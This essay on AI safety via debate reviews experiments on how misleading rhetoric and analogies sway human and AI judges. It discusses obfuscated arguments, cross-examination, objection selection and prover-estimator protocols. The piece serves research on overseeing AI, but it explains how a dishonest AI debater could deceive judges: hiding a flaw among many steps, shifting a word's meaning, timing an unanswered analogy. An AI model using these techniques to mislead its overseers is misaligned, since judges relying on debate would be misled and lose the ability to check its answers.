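This is harder to interpret because the side that spoke first won 70.8% of the time in the plain debates, slightly more than when it used one of the techniques. Compared with the plain debates, then, the techniques seem to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so some of this may be chance. But the raw percentages give little support for the assumption in Liu and colleagues' statistical model that a technique helps both speakers equally.

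Liu and colleagues first showed each altered debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric selected because it had already swayed at least one model. That makes the figure too high an estimate for ordinary rhetoric, though a debater trained to win would select its arguments in much the same way.

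Liu and colleagues also rewrote only one side's turns and left the opponent's as they were in the plain debate. This feature is more important for analogies than the first. The opponent disputed the accusation but could not respond to the new wording, so nobody told the judge that an argument rested on a fallacy. The experiment shows how misleading rhetoric affects the judge when the opponent argues the case well but does not point out the fallacy.

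The seven fallacies were hasty generalisation, straw man, false dilemma, inferring a cause from the order of events, judging a claim by its origin, begging the question and moral equivalence. False analogy was not among them. Moral equivalence comes closest, because it treats a minor wrong as if it were a serious one. The instructions to the AI model gave the example of a lawyer who says that filing evidence late is no different from destroying it. This compares a source with a target, and it fails because the two differ in intent and harm. But it is an argument about blame, whereas the life jacket analogy is used to make a prediction. Only 76 people judged the debates with fallacies of any kind, which is far too few to measure one kind separately.

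### Who noticed, and who spoke first

After giving their verdicts, the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the 297 who had read an altered debate, 88 (30%) correctly named the altered side. Of the judges who named it correctly, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the rest.

People were asked whether they had noticed bias only after they gave their verdict, so their answers don't show that noticing a trick protects people from it. Rejecting one side's case may have made them readier to call that side biased. Many were also guessing, since 49% of those who read a plain debate said they had noticed bias, almost as many as the 55% who said so after an altered one.

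Noticing the alteration also didn't make judges more accurate. Judges who named the altered side found the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. This makes sense because the altered side was the truthful one about half the time, so a judge who discounts an argument for its style will reject some right answers. A judge who distrusts every analogy will too. Judges who knew the technique from elsewhere were no better at resisting it.

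Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, Liu and colleagues always had the truthful side speak first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so judges may have done worse only because the second pair of stories was harder.

There is some evidence against that explanation. The stories come from a website where readers vote on each suspect's guilt after reading the whole story. In the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, the real culprit received 84% and 53% of the guilty votes cast for the two suspects in the debate. In the two where it spoke second, the figures were 58% and 86%. Readers evidently didn't find the second pair harder, so speaking first may be a real advantage. But the judges read debates instead of the stories, and the debates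 may have omitted or obscured clues. The only way to be sure is to run the same debates in the opposite order.

Most of the judges explained their choice. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others were right 46% of the time. Nearly all of that difference comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges against the techniques either, since 69% of those who relied on it in altered debates chose the altered side.

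The experiments also differ on whether confident judges are more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Liu and colleagues found that their most confident judges were right less than half the time. A designer who wants to act only on confident verdicts can't yet assume that those verdicts are more accurate.

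### How debate can help while style still changes verdicts

Overall, the judges in the detective experiment were right about 52% of the time. This doesn't show that debate failed, because no group judged the cases without a debate. But it does mean that these judges were unusually easy to sway with the techniques, since judges who can't tell which side is right on the merits have little else to base a decision on.

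The other experiments compared debate with an adviser who had no opponent, and Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the same debate. Both results can be true. In Liu and colleagues' model, using one of the techniques multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. Suppose that the same multiplier held for other questions:

| Judges right when neither side uses the technique | Only the misleading debater uses it | Only the truthful debater uses it |
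|---|---|---|
| 84% | 78% | 88% |
| 70% | 62% | 77% |
| 58% | 49% | 67% |

The top row starts from the accuracy that Michael and colleagues found in debates about stories. Even if only the misleading debater used the technique, judges would do better than the 74% they managed after consultancies. The bottom row starts from about the accuracy that Carro and colleagues found, and there the same technique would eliminate the benefit of the debate. The multiplier comes from four detective stories, so these numbers only illustrate how the two findings fit together. But it is plausible that style does the most harm on questions where the judge can barely follow the argument, which are also the questions for which people most need help from AI.

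If both debaters use the technique equally well, the effects cancel out and accuracy returns to its original level. But in an evenly matched debate, the technique would raise a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 59%, whichever answer it was defending. Training would therefore reward the technique, and debaters would use part of their limited space on it.

### What this suggests about analogies

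A truthful debater should find a false analogy easier to refute than jargon. The life jacket analogy contains a definite mistake that an opponent can point out. Jargon may contain nothing to refute, because it can also make a correct argument sound impressive. The opponents in Liu and colleagues' study had no chance to point out mistakes, so its estimate for fallacies could be too high for a debate in which the opponent replies. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out no effect.

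Other evidence suggests that analogies could do more harm than those techniques. Michael and colleagues blamed false intuitions for more than three times as many wrong verdicts as rhetoric and style, and comparing a problem to something familiar is a good way to create a false intuition. Their debaters could also answer with quotes, which the judge could easily check. On a question about physics or software, a truthful debater may have no evidence that is as easy to check. If speaking first is an advantage, a misleading debater who opens with an analogy could also determine how the judge thinks about the problem before the other side speaks.

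Much depends on whether the truthful debater can find the mistake. One of the 2019 physics questions was about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Without friction, both had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the misleading side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. A researcher playing both debaters was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but when she argued the truthful side she couldn't say where it went wrong. A debater who knows that melting ice leaves the water level unchanged, but can't explain what is wrong with the swimmer analogy, would have the same problem.

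## How a truthful debater can answer a misleading analogy

A debater who understands how objects float can find the mistake in the life jacket analogy, but still has to choose how to explain it. The analogy and the replies below are invented. The analogy is 197 characters long, including spaces.

| Reply | Wording | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Name a disanalogy | A life jacket is outside the swimmer, but the bubble is inside the ice. | 71 |
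| Correct the claim about the source | The pool doesn't rise. Floating things push aside their own weight of water, and nothing here got heavier. | 106 |
| Offer a counter-analogy | A plain ice cube melts without changing the water level, and so does this one. | 78 |
| Extend the analogy to an absurd result | If only the swimmer's body counts, climbing onto a raft lowers the pool as much as getting out. It doesn't, because the raft sinks deeper. | 138 |
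| Give a parallel argument | That's like saying: I moved $15 from my left pocket to my right, and the right one holds more now, so I'm richer. | 113 |
| State the mechanism | Ice and bubble weigh 900 g, so they push aside 900 g of water. The melted ice is 900 g of water, so it fills exactly that space. The level stays the same. | 154 |

### What each reply asks of the judge

Pointing out a difference between the two cases is the easiest reply and, here, the worst. The opponent can correctly answer that a bubble holds up ice just as well from the inside, and the truthful debater then loses the exchange despite defending the right answer. The error is in what the opponent implied about the pool, so no difference between a swimmer and an ice cube explains it.

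Correcting the claim about the pool addresses that mistake, but the judge has to accept a law of physics from a debater who may be lying. The opponent can offer a false law that is just as short, such as "things push aside more water when they float lower." A judge who doesn't know which law is true has learned only that the debaters disagree. The truthful debater could add some figures:

> A 70 kg swimmer floating in a 1 kg jacket pushes aside 71 litres of water, 56 with the body and 15 with the jacket. If the swimmer takes the jacket off and lets it float, the body pushes aside 70 litres and the jacket 1, so the total is still 71.

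That takes 147 characters. The judge can check the addition and see which water the opponent left out, although the total of 71 litres still comes from the disputed law.

Anyone can test the counter-analogy in a glass of water. Oberlin College's *Melting ice* explains the result by the same law of floating. The obvious reply is that this cube has a bubble in it, and what is inside the ice can matter. The puzzle comes from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. As a Physics Forums user called neorich describes it, three icebergs float in three full baths. One contains air, one unfrozen water and one a railway spike. The first two leave the water level unchanged when they melt, but the third lowers it. While the ice holds the spike up, the spike displaces its own weight of water. Once it sinks, it displaces only its own volume, which is much less water. A misleading debater could truthfully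 cite the spike to show that a test with a plain ice cube doesn't settle what happens when the ice has something inside it.

Epstein's answer deals with this by turning one case into the other. In the style of the other replies, it might read:

> Suppose the bubble were at the top of the ice and you popped it. The weight would stay the same, so the water level would too. You'd then have a plain ice cube, and those melt without changing the level.

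This takes 164 characters and gives the judge a reason to treat the two cubes alike. neorich objected that air has weight, so the level should fall when the air escapes. But 100 cubic centimetres of air weigh only about an eighth of a gram, and the surrounding air pushes up on the larger cube by the same amount, which cancels the effect. The objection is wrong, but a misleading debater could spend a whole round on it.

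A counter-analogy can also be true and still support a false conclusion. Science Feedback's *Ice cube meme misrepresents physics of sea level rise* (2019) examined a Facebook post that mocked climate campaigners by saying that a melting iceberg doesn't raise the ocean. That is roughly right, but melting ice on land does raise sea level.

Extending the analogy to a raft works if the judge has better intuitions about rafts than about life jackets. The misleading debater counted only the water displaced by the swimmer's body. By that method, someone lying on a raft displaces nothing, so climbing onto it should lower the water level as much as getting out of the pool. Most people have seen a raft settle under a person's weight and can tell that this is wrong. The misleading debater will probably object that nobody mentioned a raft, and the judge then has to see that the same counting method produced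 both results.

A debater who only states the mechanism doesn't address the swimmer, so a judge may accept the calculation and still wonder why the swimmer seemed to show the opposite. But the debater can use the same calculation to answer the opponent's next analogy, whether it involves armbands, a rubber ring or a hot-air balloon.

### Whether the reply fits

All of these replies are shorter than the analogy and fit within 250 characters. If the judge accepts the reply as it stands, the debater avoids the often-cited problem that a falsehood takes much longer to refute than to state.

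A truthful debater can run out of space when the judge needs more than a correction. The correction about the pool and its supporting figures total 254 characters, and Barnes and colleagues gave each debater 250. A terser writer could make them fit, but the limit covered all objections to an argument, which could contain up to four claims. If the debate continued with one of the objections, its text also counted towards that debater's 250 characters in the next round. A debater who made the 106-character correction first would therefore have 144 characters left for the figures, which need 147.

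In the real iceberg debate, the misleading argument was 133 characters long. Barnes and colleagues suggest a reply of about 220 characters that points out the switch in what "the iceberg" meant.

A sceptical judge can make the truthful case much longer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano break down an honest argument about three icebergs into claims for a judge to check. The part they show already has more than 20 claims, and only one branch reaches a point that a judge could settle. They thought the honest side would probably lose on one of the claims unless it went back and explained all the forces on the iceberg, including the slight lift from the surrounding air.

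### Parallel arguments

The reply about the two pockets copies the misleading argument's reasoning but reaches a conclusion that nobody would accept. André Juthe studies this method in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008). In one of his examples, someone argues that there are probably no moral principles because people can't agree on them. The reply is that people don't agree on the exact heights of mountains either, yet mountains have heights.

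Juthe thinks such a reply is stronger the more clearly the two arguments correspond and the more obviously the copy has true premises and a false conclusion. Moving money between pockets obviously leaves a person no richer. The correspondence is harder to see, because the judge has to match one pocket with the water displaced by the swimmer's body and the other with the water displaced by the jacket.

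A parallel argument shows that an argument fails, but not that its conclusion is false. A judge who accepts the point about the pockets knows that the swimmer analogy gives no reason to expect the water to rise, but doesn't yet know that the water stays level. To show that, the truthful debater still needs the calculation or something like it.

Govier and Juthe disagree about why the method works. Govier thinks the parallel argument keeps the core of the original and changes the inessential parts, so if the parallel fails, the original fails too. Juthe replies that two arguments can be parallel without having the same logical form. He cites an argument that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated but didn't endorse. The argument is that we have most reason to do what makes us happy in the long run, and also most reason to do what morality requires. The two would sometimes conflict unless something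 like a god governed the universe, so something like a god does govern it.

J. L. Mackie compared Sidgwick's argument to the reasoning of a general who knows that his army must retreat if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength. The general also knows that he must not let his army be wiped out and must not abandon his allies by retreating, so he concludes that the enemy isn't advancing in overwhelming strength. Juthe regards the general's argument as invalid and Sidgwick's as valid on its stated premises, but the comparison still shows that both make the mistake of inferring facts from what one ought to do. Juthe adds that the comparison would show this even if nobody could state the hidden false premise.

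The disagreement matters when an opponent objects that water isn't money. If the two arguments share a form, the truthful debater can state it as "one part of a total went up, so the total went up". That is clearer than the pockets example, so the debater may not need it. If the debater can't state the form, the comparison can still count on Juthe's account, but the judge has to recognise the likeness without help.

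Juthe expects hostile opponents to dismiss any comparison by saying that the two things are different. He suggests answering them with a counterexample to the general claim behind the argument, so that they have to say which features matter. The example of someone untying logs in a pond would work here, since the heavy log floats lower but the pond doesn't rise.

### How audiences react

Communication researchers call an analogy that attacks another person's argument a rebuttal analogy, a term Whaley and Holloway (1996) set out to define in *"Rebuttal" analogy*. In *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, Whaley argues that people use it partly to belittle their opponents. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz raised the possibility of a quick vote on military aid if a ceasefire in Nicaragua broke down. House Speaker Jim Wright compared this to discussing divorce terms during a wedding.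 The comparison criticizes Shultz's timing, but it also makes him look foolish.

In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), participants read one of four messages, either with a rebuttal analogy or with the same point made literally. One message defended hunting plentiful species of whale. The analogy version compared a ban on all whaling to giving up pork because one breed of pig was dying out. The literal version, which was shorter, said that some whales weren't endangered. Juthe reports that audiences saw the people who used the analogies as less ethical and less competent.

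These ratings were of the communicator, and a judge can dislike a debater but still think the debater is right. But a judge who can't follow the physics may rely on which side seems more honest, and the reply about the pockets could sound like mockery. The truthful debater can reduce that risk by dropping "that's like saying" and just saying that one part of the total increased while another decreased.

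### What remains after a correction

A judge who accepts the reply may still be influenced by the analogy. In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined results from 52 samples, totaling 6,878 people, to study how well corrections counter false information. Corrections helped a great deal, but the false information still had a large effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and also found that some of the effect remained after correction, but their estimate was much smaller, a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

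Chan and colleagues found that false information persisted more when people had thought of reasons to support it. Analogies could have this effect because they leave the judge to work out part of the argument. As the experiments on false recognition showed, the judge may later remember the result as something they read. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well after a delay or when people had encountered the false claim repeatedly. In a debate the reply comes quickly, but the misleading debater can keep repeating the claim. Corrections also worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, but a misleading debater has no reason to correct itself.

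Replacing the false explanation seems to help. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did if the report gave another cause for the fire. This is a reason to explain the actual mechanism as well as criticise the analogy. A judge who hears only that the pool doesn't rise still has no explanation of what happens to the ice. None of this research tested analogies in a debate, so we don't know how much a refuted analogy would still affect a verdict.

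### When neither debater can find the flaw

The replies so far work only if the truthful debater knows what is wrong with the analogy. Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake. Such an argument has many steps, and only a few are wrong. The truthful debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

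They show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both

A and A ⇒ F.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ claims and still only one is false, so a judge who checks m of them at random finds it with probability m/2ᵏ. After ten rounds, a judge who checks 20 of the 1,024 claims has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

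Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including the one about icebergs. But Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that they hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. They had written several such arguments and judged by eye that the method would work.

In the life jacket example, the truthful debater can identify the false step, but the judge may not give the reply enough weight. More space for the reply, figures that the judge can check or a better-informed judge could help. None of these would reveal the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because neither debater knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges could trust only arguments small enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer debate protocol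 that they believe avoids the problem, but it gives no answer if small changes in the probabilities used in the argument greatly affect the result.

Barnes and colleagues' framework treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. That rule is reasonable for the life jacket, since it makes the truthful debater explain the mistake, but it lets the wrong side win with an obfuscated argument. If judges instead rejected every long argument in which the opponent merely suspected an error, they would reject many honest ones.

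An analogy can be an obfuscated argument if it depends on many similarities. Suppose a misleading debater argues that a software update is safe because it matches last year's safe update in all 2,000 components that affect safety. In fact, one component differs in a way that matters, but neither debater knows which. If the judge checks 50 components at random, the chance of finding it is 2.5%. If the truthful debater has a test in which the update fails, the judge can look at that instead. But the debater may distrust the update only because of experience with thousands of other updates. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often can't turn such experience into steps that a layperson can verify.

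A parallel argument may be the best reply in that situation, because it can show that an argument is unreliable without finding the flaw. The truthful debater could point to an earlier update that also seemed to match its predecessor in every component and then failed. This only works if a suitable earlier case exists and the judge can tell that it is comparable. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might be suspicious if someone avoided a simpler argument about energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

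### Whether a truthful debater should use analogies at all

The best reason to use analogies is that a debater may not have space to teach the judge an unfamiliar concept. A truthful debater who refuses to use them also leaves the judge with only the opponent's analogy. And an analogy can be rigorous, as Epstein's argument about moving and popping the bubble shows.

However, Bohan and Keane's participants found plain facts more convincing than analogies, even good ones. An unnecessary analogy also gives the opponent something extra to attack. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a single objection could decide the whole debate, and in their tests the dishonest debater chose which one. A truthful debater who adds the plain ice cube to a sound calculation could therefore lose the debate in an argument about railway spikes, even though the calculation never depended on the ice cube. If judges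 reward truthful debaters for vivid comparisons, training will also teach misleading debaters to produce them.

These objections are strongest when the analogy serves as evidence. A truthful debater risks less by using an analogy to explain a mechanism, as long as the reply also says why the comparison holds. In the ice example, the debater could say, "It behaves like a plain ice cube, because the bubble adds almost no weight." This reply is 75 characters long, three fewer than the counter-analogy that gave no reason, and it already answers the objection about the spike.

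## Debate rules that make analogies easier to check

A debater trained only to win will use misleading analogies when they help, so the debate's designer has to decide how the rules should handle them. Nobody has tested any of the rules below on analogies in particular. The case for each depends on how it would work and on evidence from forecasts and other kinds of debates.

### Banning analogies

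A ban would stop the life jacket argument as written, but the misleading debater could put the same mistake in general terms:

> When a floating object loses what holds it up, it sinks lower and pushes more water aside, so the water rises.

This is an improvement in one way, because the false principle is now stated openly, so the truthful debater can attack it, and the judge no longer has the picture of the swimmer that made it feel obvious. But the truthful debater can't mention the raft, the tied logs or the plain ice cube either. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because someone would have to decide whether each phrase is a comparison or a description.

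Under a milder rule, debaters may use analogies to explain a point but not to support it. Before deciding, the judge applies the earlier test and crosses out every analogy to see what is left. Without the swimmer, the life jacket argument is only that melting lets the bubble out, so the water rises, with no reason given why the first would cause the second.

Blanchette and Dunbar's experiments suggest that judges may find it hard to forget an analogy they have read, so a designer could delete the analogies from a copy of the transcript and give it to a second judge. If the two judges disagree, the verdict may have depended on an analogy, though two people can also disagree by chance. This method needs twice as many judges, and a sound argument may be hard to follow without the analogies that explained it.

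### Writing out the mapping

Another option is to allow analogies as evidence but make debaters fill in a form, with numbered lines that the opponent can challenge. The life jacket argument might look like this:

1. A swimmer matches the ice, and a life jacket matches the air bubble.
2. When the jacket comes off, the swimmer floats lower.
3. The water level in the pool then rises.
4. This happens because a floating thing that loses its support pushes more water aside.
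5. The same is true of ice that loses its bubble, so the water rises.

The misleading debater would rather leave out line 3, which states what happens in the source, so the form needs a fixed space for it. Line 4 states the bridging principle. A truthful debater can attack either line by number without first reconstructing the opponent's argument.

The form takes about 310 characters, compared with 197 for the original analogy. That exceeds Barnes and colleagues' limit of 250, so the form would need its own limit. The rule would also exclude some sound analogies, because people often argue from analogy when they can't state the principle.

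Bohan and Keane's earlier studies suggest that a completed form may also make a bad analogy look better. The form contains only what the debater chose to include. None of the five lines includes the water that the jacket used to displace, so the opponent must be able to object that a line is missing. The rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on already allow objections to an argument's structure as well as to single claims.

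Some researchers object to making debaters set out their case in advance. A former debater who now works on AI debate raised this objection in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post about borrowing rules from competitive debating. The commenter pointed out that theorists want debate to handle arguments far too large to write out, and requiring a full written case would exclude them. That matters less for a single analogy, which needs only a few lines, than for the whole debate.

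### Resting the verdict on one line

Numbered lines help most if the debate can then concentrate on one of them. In Barnes and colleagues' rules, a round works like this:

1. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, each consisting of two to four claims.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument.
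4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.
5. When the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides which side is right in the final round.

Suppose the truthful debater objects to line 3 of the form, saying that the pool doesn't rise. If the misleading debater concedes, there is no longer a claim about the pool to apply to the ice. If the misleading debater challenges the objection, the next round is only about the pool, and the judge can ignore ice, bubbles and melting until that dispute is settled.

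Barnes and colleagues considered this their most promising set of rules, but they gave no figures for how often the truthful side won.

The outcome depends heavily on who chooses the objection. Barnes and colleagues did not settle who should choose and, to be cautious, let the misleading debater do it. If the truthful debater had also objected that a jacket is outside the swimmer while the bubble is inside the ice, the misleading debater would choose that objection and probably win. Under this rule, truthful debaters should raise an objection only if they would let it decide the whole debate.

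A judge also can't assume that a conceded objection was a good one. Barnes and colleagues explain that a misleading debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better chance than that. The truthful debater, who is winning comfortably, may concede a bad objection because disputing it would be riskier than accepting it.

### Cross-examination

Even after the debate has narrowed to one line, a misleading debater can escape by changing what a word means. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a misleading debater claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent says that only one prime lies between 5 and 10, the debater replies that "between" includes 5. If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the debater replies that "between" excludes 5.

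Cross-examination makes debaters settle what they mean before they know which meaning will be useful. It works as follows:

1. The questioner picks something the opponent wrote earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from the moment just after it wrote that text. The copy knows nothing about what happened later in the debate.
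3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may repeat the question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times. The copies can't communicate with each other.
5. The questioner picks an answer and shows it to the judge with the question, in place of an ordinary argument. The judge doesn't have to read the rest.

In the life jacket debate, the truthful debater could ask:

> When the swimmer "sinks deeper and pushes more water aside", do you mean the body alone, or the body and the jacket together?

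| The copy's answer | The truthful debater's next move |
|---|---|
| The body alone | Agree that the body goes from displacing 56 litres to 70, but challenge the step to the water level, because the jacket no longer displaces its 15 litres |
| The body and the jacket together | Challenge the claim itself, because the total was 71 litres and is now 71 or 70 |
| Some copies give one answer and some the other | Show the judge that the answers contradict each other |
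| No clear answer | Rephrase the question, then show the judge that the opponent won't answer it |

An even simpler question is whether the pool's water level rises when the jacket comes off. If the misleading debater answers yes, they have made a false claim about something the judge can picture. If they answer no, the analogy gives no reason to expect the water around the ice to rise. The question also works against the shorter version of the analogy that leaves out the water level, because the debater has to state the conclusion that the judge would otherwise have to infer.

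Cross-examination removes ambiguity, but the judge doesn't learn any physics from it. A misleading debater can lie clearly and consistently, saying every time that the body and the jacket together displace more water than before, and the truthful debater still has to persuade the judge that this is false. Cross-examination also doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, since neither debater knows which step to ask about.

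Letting the questioner pick which answer the judge sees can also make a truthful debater appear to contradict itself. Suppose the debater words an answer badly 5% of the time. If the opponent asks ten independent copies of the debater the same question, the chance of getting at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten answers, or how many copies gave each answer, would make an occasional slip easier to recognise.

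In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can do. Barnes and colleagues say that it raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, the rule may make training unstable, because a misleading debater's copies must agree on answers that its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, who must match their teammates' moves without a private signal. They think the game may have no stable solution.

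People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer can go back to the relevant round, have the opponent commit to that answer, and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but reported no success rates.

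The other substitute uses teams of two and was untested when it was proposed. One member of each team leaves the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed an answer to suit the debate, the opponent's absent partner returns, reads only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then tries to guess which answer came from the person who had been away, and a correct guess wins the debate. One reader pointed out that under this rule a team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge at once, because a blind guess wins half the time.

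### Collecting several cases before the argument starts

These rules don't stop a debater from searching for the one source that happens to look good. As the earlier calculation showed, an analogy found that way may be almost worthless as evidence. Forecasters have tried to avoid this by collecting several cases before drawing a conclusion.

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts relied on unaided judgment. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each case was, and matched each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. In this method, an administrator then derives the forecast from the experts' answers.

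| Forecasts | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two cases and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The unaided experts did only slightly better than chance. The 60% figure doesn't show that a second analogy improves a forecast, because experts who could think of two cases and had lived through one probably knew more to begin with. Working together didn't make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

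In a related study of unaided experts, high confidence also didn't indicate greater accuracy. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of 68 high-confidence forecasts were accurate, compared with 41% of 35 low-confidence ones. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but it gives debate designers no reason to trust an analogy more because the debater seems sure of it.

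Evidence from business supports the same conclusion. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. A reference class is a group of comparable cases, such as past investments of the same type. They also used film revenues to test a method they call similarity-based forecasting.

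For the ice cube, a list of cases might look like this:

| Case | Water level |
|---|---|
| A swimmer takes off a life jacket and leaves it floating | Stays the same |
| Two logs tied together come apart | Stays the same |
| A plain ice cube melts in a glass of water | Stays the same |
| An iceberg with a railway spike in it melts in a bath | Falls |
| A freshwater iceberg melts in the sea | Rises very slightly |

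The misleading debater can now point to a real case in which the water rises, but the judge can see that it is the exception and ask what makes it different. Salt water is denser than fresh water, so the iceberg displaces slightly less than the volume of its meltwater. The ice cube in the question floats in fresh water, so this doesn't apply.

Structured analogies reduce selective choice of cases because the list includes cases that support the opposite conclusion, and because the person who supplies the cases doesn't draw the conclusion. But Green and Armstrong's experts had no side to defend, whereas debaters who already know their side will list whatever helps them. One solution could be to have a copy of the model write the list before anyone assigns it an answer to defend. Someone would also have to check the outcomes, because the list is no use if the first row contains an error, such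 as recording that the pool rises.

Debaters can also abuse reference classes by dismissing every difference between cases as an excuse. *The Outside View's Domain* parodies this in a dialogue. Plato argues that life comes from death as waking comes from sleep, and his companion replies that these are different things. Plato answers that research favours the outside view, and accuses his companion of pointing out differences only to avoid the obvious conclusion. A debate rule should therefore let debaters argue that a case doesn't belong in the reference class.

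### Who speaks first

Speaking order matters because whoever speaks last can introduce an analogy that nobody gets to answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares two formats. In sequential debates, the second debater sees the first's argument before replying in the same round, and also has the last word. In simultaneous debates, each debater sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds.

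Four AI models debated 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, in three turns of about 200 words each, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In the sequential format, the judge significantly favoured the second debater. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether this made verdicts less accurate, but an advantage that depends on speaking order can't help the judge find the truth.

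Liu and colleagues found the opposite with human judges, who favoured the side that spoke first. The experiments also used different questions and formats, so they don't establish that people and AI models react differently to speaking order. For now, a designer can't protect judges from a misleading analogy by always having the truthful side speak first or last. Outside an experiment, nobody knows which side is truthful.

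When debaters write simultaneously, both have the same information. The judge still has to read one argument before the other, so Carro and colleagues had the judge assess each simultaneous debate in both orders. With human judges, a designer could show each order to a different person. Because neither debater can answer the other's opening analogy until the next round, the rules should require at least two rounds before a verdict. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had stopped after one round in a quarter of their wrong verdicts.

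Another rule comes from American competitive policy debate, where, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, debaters present their arguments in long opening speeches and can't introduce new ones in the final rebuttals. In AI debate, this rule would have stopped the critic that approved a solution from denouncing it in the last turn. It would also stop a misleading debater from holding back the life jacket argument until the truthful side could no longer reply.

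The former debater who commented on the post suggested a more flexible version that allows a new argument if it responds directly to something new. That would let a truthful debater answer a new analogy with a counter-analogy, but a misleading debater could disguise a new analogy as a reply, and the judge would have to notice this. The commenter also described letting a debater give up a little of its reward for an extra round, which a truthful debater could use to answer a false analogy made in the last turn.

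Debating rules aren't necessarily safe to copy just because they have been used in competitions for decades. David Africa, a former champion who has experimented with AI debate, commented that human debaters learn to speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward these habits. He also warned that giving debaters different roles makes the game harder to analyse and may weaken the benefits of training a model against itself.

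### Prover-estimator debate

The rules so far assume that the truthful debater can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for cases where neither debater can. Buhl and colleagues rely on this protocol.

One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimates turn out to be, and the prover gains only if it was right about the direction of the error.

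In the earlier software update example, a debater claims that all 2,000 components match last year's, but one doesn't. The estimator can give each component a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the bad one and still judge the overall claim false, since one of them must be bad. The prover doesn't know which component differs, so it will almost certainly pick a sound one, where the estimate is off by only 0.05 percentage points. The prover then earns almost nothing, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw. A real debate would have to divide the components in stages, because the estimator in the proof needs a great deal of computation when one step has many subclaims.

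But suppose all 2,000 components do match. A misleading estimator can give exactly the same probabilities, and a truthful prover again finds only tiny errors. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it rejects the argument in both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety.

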